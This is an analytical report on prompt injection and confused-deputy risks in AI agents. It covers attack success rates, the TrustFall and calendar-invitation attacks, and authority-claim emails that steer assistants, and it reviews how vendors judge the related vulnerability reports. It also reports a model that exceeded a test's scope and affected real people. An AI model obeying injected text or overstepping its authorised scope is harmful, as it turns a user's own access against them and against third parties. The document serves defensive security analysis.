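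*SudoBench* also shows why the two kinds of confused deputy need different checks. If the user lacks permission for an action, a program can look this up in an access list and block the action. An access list can't stop an action caused by an untrusted author, because that requires identifying which text caused the action.

### What agent frameworks check

Many developers build agents with a framework, which is ready-made code that connects a model to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of two popular frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The paper assumes that an attacker has already steered the model and looks at what the framework does with the resulting tool call.

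All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can use. The paper calls this a capability gate, using "capability" in a different sense from Hardy's. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if it does not comply. They may check that an account number is text, for example, but not that the business wants to pay that account. Stripe's toolkit also relies on access keys that limit the kinds of operation available, but within those limits its public code forwards the amounts and customers the model chose.

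To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave a LangChain agent a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's payments. The payment system was a mock-up, and a fixed tool call naming an attacker's account simulated the output of a compromised model. LangChain executed the call, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

The paper's own control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's list. ScopeGate is an ordinary program between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the policy covers the tool, restricted values are on the approved lists, any payment is within a ceiling, and any action that must not repeat carries a key to prevent repetition. It also blocks the call if an error occurs. The lists must come from a person or system that the model cannot influence, because otherwise an attacker who could steer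 the model could make it approve the attacker's account.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade it, which used tricks such as invisible characters and look-alike letters. These tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a payment amount because the comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and could adapt over 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

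One person designed both the control and the attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how the control would fare against a determined outsider. The finding about the frameworks is easier to verify because it is based on their code. It concerns their defaults, and developers can add checks or human approval themselves. Mellafe Zuvic does not allege a specific vulnerability in any of the three products.

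The merchant in this example is allowed to change the payment account, so a check of the merchant's permissions would have passed. ScopeGate succeeded because someone had written a narrower rule in advance. Writing such a rule is practical for a business that pays into one known account, but Ana would find it much harder to list everyone her agent may email and every file it may attach.

### An inherently confusable deputy

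David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as web developers did by adding secret values to forms. He thinks prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and to limit those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

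His claim that the risk "can't be mitigated" is about confusion inside the model. The consequences can still be limited. ScopeGate blocked the payment to the attacker's account in a test that assumed the attacker had complete control of the model's output.

David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Ana's agent could do only what a stranger could do while it read the stranger's email, so the stranger would gain nothing. But the agent also could not pay an invoice from the stranger, even if Ana wanted it paid.

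## How often are current agents steered by content, and what has it cost?

The best models of late 2026 resist most injected instructions, but published attack success rates against them still range from 0% to about 10%, depending on the model and the test. If a stranger's text almost never steered an agent, security teams could apply the account exclusion to agents without doing much harm. There is much less public evidence about actual losses than about success rates.

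### Test results for current models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

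The results for Opus 5 give a rough baseline. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Programming agents also do well. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario.

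OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The larger GPT-6 Astra failed on 8.5% of indirect injections, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), a post by a German IT firm. OpenAI has since replaced both models with version 6.2.

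These developers test their own models in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, tested models from several developers on the same office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It added attacks modelled on ones the company's researchers had found in real use.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
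|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor's office tasks | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Programming, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor's office tasks | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor's office tasks | 7.6% |
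| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor's office tasks | 2.4% |

PromptArmor's margins of error, 4.2 percentage points either way for Fable 5.2 and 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, are too wide to establish which of the two is safer. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that attacks work. But the gap between strong and weak models is far too large to be noise. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models tested, and in 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. A user who picks a cheaper or older model may be taking a much larger risk than they would expect from the leading developers' system cards.

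Opus 5 has three different rates in the table, so none of them should be treated as the chance that an email will hijack Ana's agent. The rate depends on the task, the tools, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

How often content steers an agent also depends on safeguards outside the model. When Anthropic tested the older Opus 4.5 in a browser, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Safeguards reduced the success rate by a smaller proportion in a harder test of Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, in which the agent operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a programming test, attacks on the same model succeeded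 0% of the time.

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote that the success rate of injection attacks "drops to ~0" when Claude Code combines Opus 5's training, probes that look for injections, and Auto Mode. This is the strongest argument for leaving the exclusion alone. Whether it is strong enough depends on how close to zero the rate is and whether it stays there when attackers try new methods.

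### How a small rate accumulates

Let p be the chance that one hostile item, such as an email or a web page, steers the agent, and let n be the number of hostile items it reads. The agent escapes only if it resists every one of them. If the items are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance is about 63%. Lowering it to 1% for the same n would require p to be about 0.001%.

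Most email is harmless, and n includes only the hostile items. Suppose Ana's agent reads 100 emails a day and one in every thousand contains an injection. The agent would read about 37 hostile emails a year, and at p = 0.1% the chance that at least one succeeds is under 4%. Ana might accept that risk. A company with a thousand such employees would receive about 36,500 hostile emails a year and should expect about 37 successful attacks. An agent's maker has far more users, so it has to plan for successful attacks even if most of its customers never experience one.

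The formula assumes that each item's chance of success doesn't depend on what happened to the others, which isn't true of repeated attempts on one target. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in Gray Swan's test got through 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

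A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If half of them could never be broken, for example, no number of attempts could take the success rate above 50%. In general, when p varies between scenarios and E stands for the average over them,

1 − E[(1 − p)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^n

The right-hand side is the simple formula evaluated at the average rate, so it overstates the danger of repeating an attack on the same target.

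Other departures from independence make matters worse. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p over successive attempts. Because many people run the same model, an email that works on one agent will probably work on others. This may not raise the average number of successes, but they can happen together, before the maker notices the first.

### Attacks that look like ordinary requests

Early tests mostly used fixed attacks. AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, puts malicious text in the output of an agent's tools and typically counts an attack as successful when the agent makes a forbidden tool call. LLMail-Inject, a public contest in 2025, added attacks that people wrote and refined against a defended email assistant. Models have since become much better at recognising the wording of such attacks, so attackers have less reason to use it.

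*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports that fixed attacks against an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time. An automated attacker that manipulated the circumstances of the request, such as who seemed to have approved it, succeeded 96.7% of the time. A developer who had tested only the fixed attacks would have considered the assistant nearly immune. The experiments used models of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generation, and newer ones may resist better.

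Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their explanation on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether information is appropriate to share depends on the norms of the situation as well as on the information itself. For example, a patient's test results may go to the patient's doctor but not to an employer. Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. They apply the same five parameters to an agent's actions, treating whoever originated the request as the sender and the authority the user has delegated as the conditions.

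On this account, an injection supplies a false value for one of the parameters. Text that poses as a system message falsifies the sender. An email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it may falsify the authority. Nothing in the email looks like an attack, and if the approval is real, the agent should probably act on it. The problem is therefore whether the claim is true, which looking for instructions hidden in data doesn't establish.

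Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote thousands of business emails in pairs that differed by one clause. One version contained a claim that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other had a neutral request in its place. They ran two of Meta's injection-detection classifiers on the emails. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart.

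They then tried the emails on Llama 3.3, an older open model, and on SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injections. The user had asked only for a summary, so neither model should have replied to any of the emails. Llama replied to 54.0% of those that claimed authority, and SecAlign to 88.2%. Both replied to the neutral emails almost as often, which suggests that they were bad at working out what the user had authorised, whether or not an email claimed authority. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 attacks from LLMail-Inject, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious, while Llama reported 89.8%. Training against recognisable attacks had not taught SecAlign to judge whether a request was within the user's instructions, and had made it worse at warning the user.

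In another of their experiments, messages contained more than one request, and an agent that had permission for one treated it as permission for a second in up to 65% of cases.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally from this that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can always choose a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. An agent that can't check such claims will sometimes be fooled if it accepts them, and will ignore genuine approvals if it rejects them. Even with all five parameters right, the agent must still judge whether the action is in the user's interest. For example, an email might urge the agent to confirm a meeting at once because an important client is about to leave, which is a good reason only if the client exists.

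Like Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof, this argument depends on the agent having no outside evidence. An agent that can look up the refund in the company's approval records no longer has to guess about that refund. The word "always" in the title is about what is possible, so Ana can't use it to estimate how often her agent will be fooled. The argument does show that better detection of injected instructions won't be enough by itself.

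Attackers may not need to supply an instruction or an argument, because false data can also mislead agents into actions the user never wanted. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found critical vulnerabilities of this kind in widely used products. Attackers could cause unwanted clicks through browser agents such as Claude in Chrome, and run their own code through programming agents including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Choi and colleagues attribute the vulnerabilities to agents' failure to separate trusted from untrusted data.

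### OpenAI's case for limiting the effect

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company still uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to search automatically for attacks on its browser agent so that it can fix the weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

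OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) sets out a second line of defence. It starts from the observation that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email disguised as routine personnel work, which succeeded in half of the tests with a particular user request. To catch such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary facts.

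OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some of the lies will succeed, so the employer also sets a refund limit in the payment system. The limit applies whether or not the worker believes the customer.

OpenAI describes the same idea for software in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the agent, such as an email it reads. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a defence at the sink can still stop it after the source has influenced the model. Safe Url, a mechanism in ChatGPT, is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks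 the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

This is a sensible response to the figures above, because if p cannot reach zero and n is large, the remaining way to reduce the expected loss is to limit the damage from each successful attack. OpenAI says its safety training already stops most of the attacks it knows of, and that Safe Url is for the rest. But the protection covers only the sinks the designers have identified. A check on outgoing information would not stop a steered agent from deleting Ana's files, and a limit like the refund cap is easier to choose for a shop than for someone's whole digital life.

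### Documented cases

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, showed that an injection could take data out of a workplace assistant without any action by the user. It was catalogued as a vulnerability even though the assistant was using access it legitimately had. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack, so the case shows that data was at risk but not that any was stolen.

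Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This average is little help in estimating the total cost, which also depends on how many breaches there were, including any that went unnoticed.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft to involve an organisation's own AI tool. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

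How much the tool mattered is disputed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. The tool may not have been decisive, since attackers have robbed exchanges without it before.

Whether the account exclusion applies would depend on what access the attackers had when they took over the tool. If they already controlled an employee's account with the same powers, the tool was convenient but gave them no new authority. If they steered it from outside, or if it could reach systems that the employee could not, it gave them a great deal of new authority. It would be wrong to attribute the whole $6.3 billion to prompt injection, or to leave the tool out because the thieves also used older methods.

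Agents can also do harm without an attacker, so limits on their authority matter even when nothing they read is meant to mislead them. Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 under permissive conditions, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

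## Which vulnerability reports do agent makers reject, and are they right?

Agent makers tend to reject a report when the attack relies on something the user installed, trusted or switched on. They are right if the attacker already had the user's permissions, and mostly wrong if the attacker could only send text. Reports involving software projects that the user agreed to trust are harder to judge, because they depend on exactly what the user agreed to.

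### Attackers who can run code or edit the agent's settings

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines and message through chat apps. Under its *Security trust model*, anyone who can edit the assistant's configuration files counts as a trusted operator. If malware already running as Ana edits those files, the account exclusion holds, as it did for Chen's settings file.

Write access to the files is not always as powerful as the ability to run code, though. If Ana keeps the configuration in a folder she shares with a colleague, the colleague can edit it but can't run programs on her laptop. An edit that makes the assistant run a command would give the colleague that ability. OpenClaw's rule is sound for most personal computers, because anyone who can edit a user's private settings there can nearly always run programs as that user too.

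An agent running as Ana can often change its own settings, so a stranger whose email steers the agent may get them edited without first having write access. Treating people with write access as trusted operators does not settle that case.

Anthropic addresses a similar problem in the May 2026 rules of its bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reports. In Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode, the agent can change any file in the current folder, and other software may then run some of those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible for this. That is reasonable if Claude makes a mistake in work the user requested. It is less convincing if a stranger's text caused the edit, because the user agreed to skip prompts for edits, not to run a stranger's program.

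The argument also depends on the user having chosen a looser setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, terminal sessions now start in Auto mode, where a classifier model, rather than the user, reviews actions. A user who never changed the default did not choose that setting.

### Projects the user has agreed to trust

When a user first starts a programming agent in a folder, the agent typically asks whether the user trusts the folder. The question matters because a project can come with settings for the agent, including a list of MCP servers to start, and starting a local server runs a command on the user's machine.

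*TrustFall*, which the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026, describes a project whose settings both define a server and approve it in advance. Once the user accepts the folder, Claude Code starts the server with all the user's permissions, and the server's code runs before the model calls any tool. The attack does not need a prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injection would not prevent it.

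Anthropic declined the report. In its view, a user who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's whole configuration, so whatever runs afterwards has the user's permission. This view has good precedent, since security teams do not blame the operating system for what a downloaded program does after the user chooses to run it.

Anthropic has also applied the line consistently, fixing flaws that let a project run code before the user had consented or without asking at all. One flaw, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-59536, let Claude Code start a project's servers before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic changed the order in October 2025. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, CVE-2026-40068 let a malicious project pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code then skipped the dialog and ran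 the project's commands. Anthropic fixed this flaw even though the attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder.

A related flaw took more than one attempt to fix. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and a project's Git settings can make Git commands start other programs. Claude Code used to run one of these commands before it showed the dialog. Anthropic removed that command, but Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, reports that other Git commands still ran before the dialog and that one allowed the same kind of attack. Anthropic had fixed this too by 16 December 2025.

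In each of these cases, an attacker who could only offer Ana a folder ended up running code as her without her deciding to trust it, so the attacker clearly gained authority. But once she accepts the folder, Anthropic treats the project's author as already having all the permissions of her account.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw its boundary at the dialog, but disputes that users know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1 of Claude Code, the dialog warned that a project's configuration could run code, and it let users trust the folder with its servers turned off. Anthropic then replaced the warning with a "Quick safety check" that asks whether the user created or trusts the project. The new text gives some warning by saying that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but "here" is misleading because a server can read anything on the machine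 that the user can, including access keys and other projects.

Anthropic handles a similar setting more cautiously. If a project's settings try to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, the user sees a separate red warning with exit as the default answer. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is defence in depth. Even so, a user who has seen the red warning could reasonably assume that a plain dialog isn't approving anything as dangerous.

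Adversa AI found that three other coding agents also start a project's servers as soon as the user trusts the folder. All four make trust the default answer, but they differ in how much information they show the user.

| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them by name? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

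Gemini CLI can list the servers that are about to start, so Claude Code could too. Anthropic was entitled to reject the claim that TrustFall bypasses its trust boundary, but the dialog is still a defect, and Anthropic could fix it without moving the boundary.

Datadog Security Labs found that OpenAI's Codex starts the local servers defined in a project's configuration once the user trusts the folder, but asks for a second review of hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events. The second review would be unnecessary if trusting a folder were informed consent to everything in it.

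According to Anthropic's current documentation, servers listed in a project's configuration file have their own approval prompt, although some sessions skip it. The prompt would stop TrustFall only if the project's settings could not approve those servers in advance.

Consent is harder to infer when the project changes after the user has accepted it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a developer who trusts their own project and, months later, receives a proposed change from a stranger. The developer switches to the stranger's version to review it and opens Claude Code. A server defined in the proposed change starts before the developer types anything.

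Anthropic replied that this was working as designed. Trust in a folder covers whatever the user later brings into it, including other versions of the project, as in Microsoft's code editor VS Code. A malicious change to a project the user already trusts is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". A practical argument for this rule is that projects change constantly, and users who see a prompt at every change will stop reading it.

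But the rule counts reviewing a change as accepting it. Developers review a stranger's change to decide whether to trust it, and in this attack the code runs before they can decide. Before the attack, the stranger could only propose changes, so the exclusion isn't justified here, even if it is for the project the developer originally accepted. Immersive Labs suggests that Claude Code record a fingerprint of the files that can start programs and ask again if one changes. It concedes that some users would click through the new prompt, but they would see far fewer prompts than if every change triggered one.

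Unattended runs have no dialog. Some projects run an agent as part of continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds and tests each proposed change. According to Anthropic's documentation in August 2026, Claude Code does not verify trust when it runs non-interactively. In a test on its own project, Adversa AI used a malicious server definition to collect the CI machine's stored secrets without anyone pressing a key.

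Whoever set up the CI system chose to run an agent on proposed changes, so the user's side is partly responsible. But Anthropic cannot rely on the user having accepted a dialog that never appeared. Google treated a comparable design as a vulnerability. Gemini CLI automatically trusted project folders in CI, and Google fixed this in April 2026 after the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 (The Hacker News, 2026).

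### People who can only send text

*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published by the browser security company LayerX in February 2026, describes how a calendar invitation could lead to code running on the recipient's computer, even though an invitation gives its sender much less control than a software project does. Extensions for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, are MCP servers that users install with one click. They run outside any sandbox, with the user's permissions.

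LayerX wrote a calendar event with instructions to download some code and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude followed the instructions using another extension that can run commands. The event contained no hidden text, and Claude did not ask for confirmation.

LayerX itself rated the flaw 10 out of 10. Anthropic declined to fix it, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic reasoned that users choose which servers to install and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has let these tools run without prompts, and advised users to be as careful with them as with any third-party software.

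The user's choices do matter, because someone who installs a tool for running commands and lets it run without prompts has removed the checks most likely to stop this attack. LayerX's score reflects the damage a successful attack could do, not how many people have such a setup. LayerX counts more than 10,000 users of the affected extensions, but not all of them will have this combination of tools and permissions.

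But the comparison with third-party software does not cover the author of the calendar event. A person who installs a program decides to trust its developer, and the extension's developer did nothing wrong here. The attacker was the event's author, who previously could only put an event in a calendar and could now run code as the user. Anthropic explained why Claude had permission to run commands, but not why the event's author should be able to use that permission. The account exclusion therefore does not justify the rejection.

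Microsoft made the opposite decision about Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Capsule Security, a company that studies AI agents, found that a stranger could write instructions in the comments field of a form. An agent that later processed the form would collect customer records and email them out, even when Microsoft's safety checks flagged the behaviour, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

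Microsoft fixed the flaw and assigned it CVE-2026-21520. The official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists a severity of 7.5 and specifies that the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. Microsoft therefore scored the flaw as an attack by an outsider.

Capsule called it highly unusual to assign such a number to an injection in an agent platform, according to SC Media's *After the identity fix*. The commentary also notes that the patch closed one route for stealing data but left the confused-deputy problem in place. But Microsoft had already given EchoLeak a number in 2025, and in January 2026 it patched Reprompt, another attack that stole data through Copilot, The Next Web reported.

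Capsule reported a very similar attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in which the stranger fills in a public sales enquiry form. Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the data theft "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that requiring manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

In all three cases, the attacker started with the ability to submit text. The companies' decisions differed partly because some companies control more of their product than others. Microsoft runs Copilot Studio on its own servers and could fix it for every customer at once, whereas Claude Desktop's extensions run on users' machines. That makes a fix harder for Anthropic, but it doesn't change what the attacker gained. Control also doesn't explain Salesforce's answer, since Salesforce hosts Agentforce itself.

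Google's decisions on vulnerability reports about Antigravity, its programming environment, depended on what it had promised. Soon after its release in November 2025, researchers reported that injected text could make it run commands and leak files. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that, by default, the model decided which commands were safe to run without asking. Google told one researcher that this was "intended behavior". It also published a list of known issues that included code execution and data theft by injection. Willison noted that these were ineligible for rewards, although Google was working on them.

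*XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes an exception to the list, which says Google wants a report if the attack works while automatic command execution is off. Pillar Security later found an injection that ran code despite Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting. Google fixed it within two months and paid a reward, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. Cursor issued an alert in February 2026 for an injection that could escape Cursor's sandbox, The Hacker News reported.

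Under a written rule, OpenClaw's developers close reports of prompt injection alone and consider only those in which the attack also bypasses a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This is consistent with their advice to users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage. Because the developers already make that assumption, they learn nothing new from a report that shows only that someone manipulated the model.

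The default settings are a bigger problem. By default, OpenClaw lets the assistant run commands on the user's machine without approval, which its developers describe as intentional and "not a vulnerability by itself". A stranger's email could then take over the account without bypassing anything, so OpenClaw would not accept a report of the attack. The rule helps sort reports, but it can't show that the defaults are safe.

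Google has also rejected a report of an attack on Gemini, its AI assistant, as social engineering, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. The attacker puts invisible text in an email, and Gemini reads it while summarising the message. Google's objection is reasonable if the harm occurs only when the user believes a misleading summary. But if Gemini acts on the text, the attacker has not deceived the user, who can't see the text.

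### What bounty rules accept

Most large makers now invite at least some reports of injection. Google launched a bounty for AI products in October 2025, and OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists qualifying examples. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 for security flaws in its assistant. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March for problems that may not meet its definition of a security vulnerability.

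| Maker | Reports it invites | Reports it normally excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Injections that take harmful actions, such as unlocking a door, or send a user's email to the attacker | Antigravity's known issues |
| Microsoft | Flaws in Copilot with a security impact on customers | Injections that affect only the attacker; some problems that depend on user configuration |
| OpenAI | Injections that hijack a victim's agent at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules |
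| Anthropic | Ways around Claude Code's approval prompt for commands | Jailbreaks; effects of auto-accept-edits mode |
| OpenClaw | Bypasses of a policy, login check or sandbox | Injection alone |

Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker. The reasoning is the same as for the account exclusion, since people who trick their own assistant gain nothing. An email that steers Ana's agent affects Ana, so this rule would not exclude it. Microsoft's exclusion for user configuration is less clear-cut and could cover cases like the one Salesforce dismissed.

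Anthropic warned in May that it would probably close new reports about the approval prompt as duplicates because it was working on a broader fix. A valid report can therefore earn no reward, so the number of rewards a maker pays is a poor measure of how many real problems researchers have found.

OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes attacks that matter at scale, such as an email that hijacks one agent in ten. OpenAI can reasonably use the threshold to decide which reports to pay for, but shouldn't assume that the attacks it excludes are harmless.

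### Unpatchable flaws and shared responsibility

A maker that rejects a report may mean that it cannot patch the problem, or that it does not consider itself responsible for the risk. The first is a technical claim. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". That describes language models fairly, but makers can still close particular routes to harm, as Microsoft did in Copilot Studio and Google did in Antigravity. LayerX proposed closing one such route by keeping calendar data from reaching a tool that runs commands unless the user has agreed at least once.

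Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the calendar attack, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies need users to give their products deep access but do not consider themselves responsible if data is lost. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each layer. The term comes from cloud computing, where the provider typically secures the data centre and customers secure their own accounts and settings.

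The idea is useful only if each duty goes to someone who can carry it out. Ana can decide which extensions to install and which accounts to connect, but she can't predict when Claude will pass text from her calendar to a tool that runs commands. The developer of that tool can fix its code but doesn't know what else she has installed. Anthropic designs the program that connects them, so it is in the best position to restrict dangerous combinations.

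Anthropic also distributes the extensions through its own marketplace. According to its documentation, it reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit any MCP server for security. A listing is therefore not proof of safety, and under a shared-responsibility model, users would need to be told this before they install anything.

Companies can do more to protect themselves than Ana can. Adversa AI recommends that they block unapproved servers through centrally managed settings, which a downloaded project cannot override. An individual could do the same, but would first have to know that the settings exist and what they do. If both had the same duties, most of the risk would fall on individuals, who are less able to reduce it.

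A maker can accept responsibility for a risk without calling every report of one a vulnerability. OpenAI's safety bounty separates the two, and Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. Anthropic could also restore the warning about servers to its folder dialog without conceding that TrustFall crossed a boundary.

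## Why do operating systems and browsers give the agent everything the user has?

Desktop operating systems decide what a program may do mainly by which user started it, so an agent that Ana starts gets Ana's permissions, as her text editor does. Browsers keep websites apart by restricting the scripts inside each page. A browser agent works outside the pages, with Ana's logins, so it can carry information from one site to another as she could. Both designs are much older than agents, and critics were objecting to the desktop one twenty years ago.

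### Programs inherit the user's identity

On Unix-family systems such as Linux and macOS, every process carries numbers that identify a user. The Linux man page *credentials(7)* describes how Linux uses them. The real user ID records who owns the process. The effective user ID determines most of its permissions, and a third ID, which normally matches the effective one, determines which files the process may open. A new process gets copies of all these IDs from the process that starts it.

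Suppose Ana's user ID is 1000 and Ben's is 1001. Ana opens a terminal, which starts a shell, which starts her agent, and the agent runs `cat`, a command that prints a file. All four processes run under user ID 1000. Ana and Ben each have a bank statement that only its owner may read. The kernel lets `cat` open Ana's statement because the file's owner is also 1000, but it refuses to open Ben's, whose owner is 1001. The result is the same whether Ana typed the command or the model produced it after reading a stranger's email.

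Windows gets the same result with an access token. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, Windows creates the token when a user logs in with the correct password. The token identifies the user's account and groups and lists privileges. Every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy, which Windows checks when the process tries to use a protected file. A program can create a restricted token with fewer privileges, but a developer has to write the code to do so.

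These checks suit a computer that several people share. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), named "multiple use" as their key concern. In one example, an airline's booking agents may make and cancel reservations, while its boarding agents may also print the passenger list. The computer must distinguish the two groups of staff, but not an employee from the programs the employee runs. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. On Ana's laptop, the principal is Ana, not the agent.

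### A card game with all its user's authority

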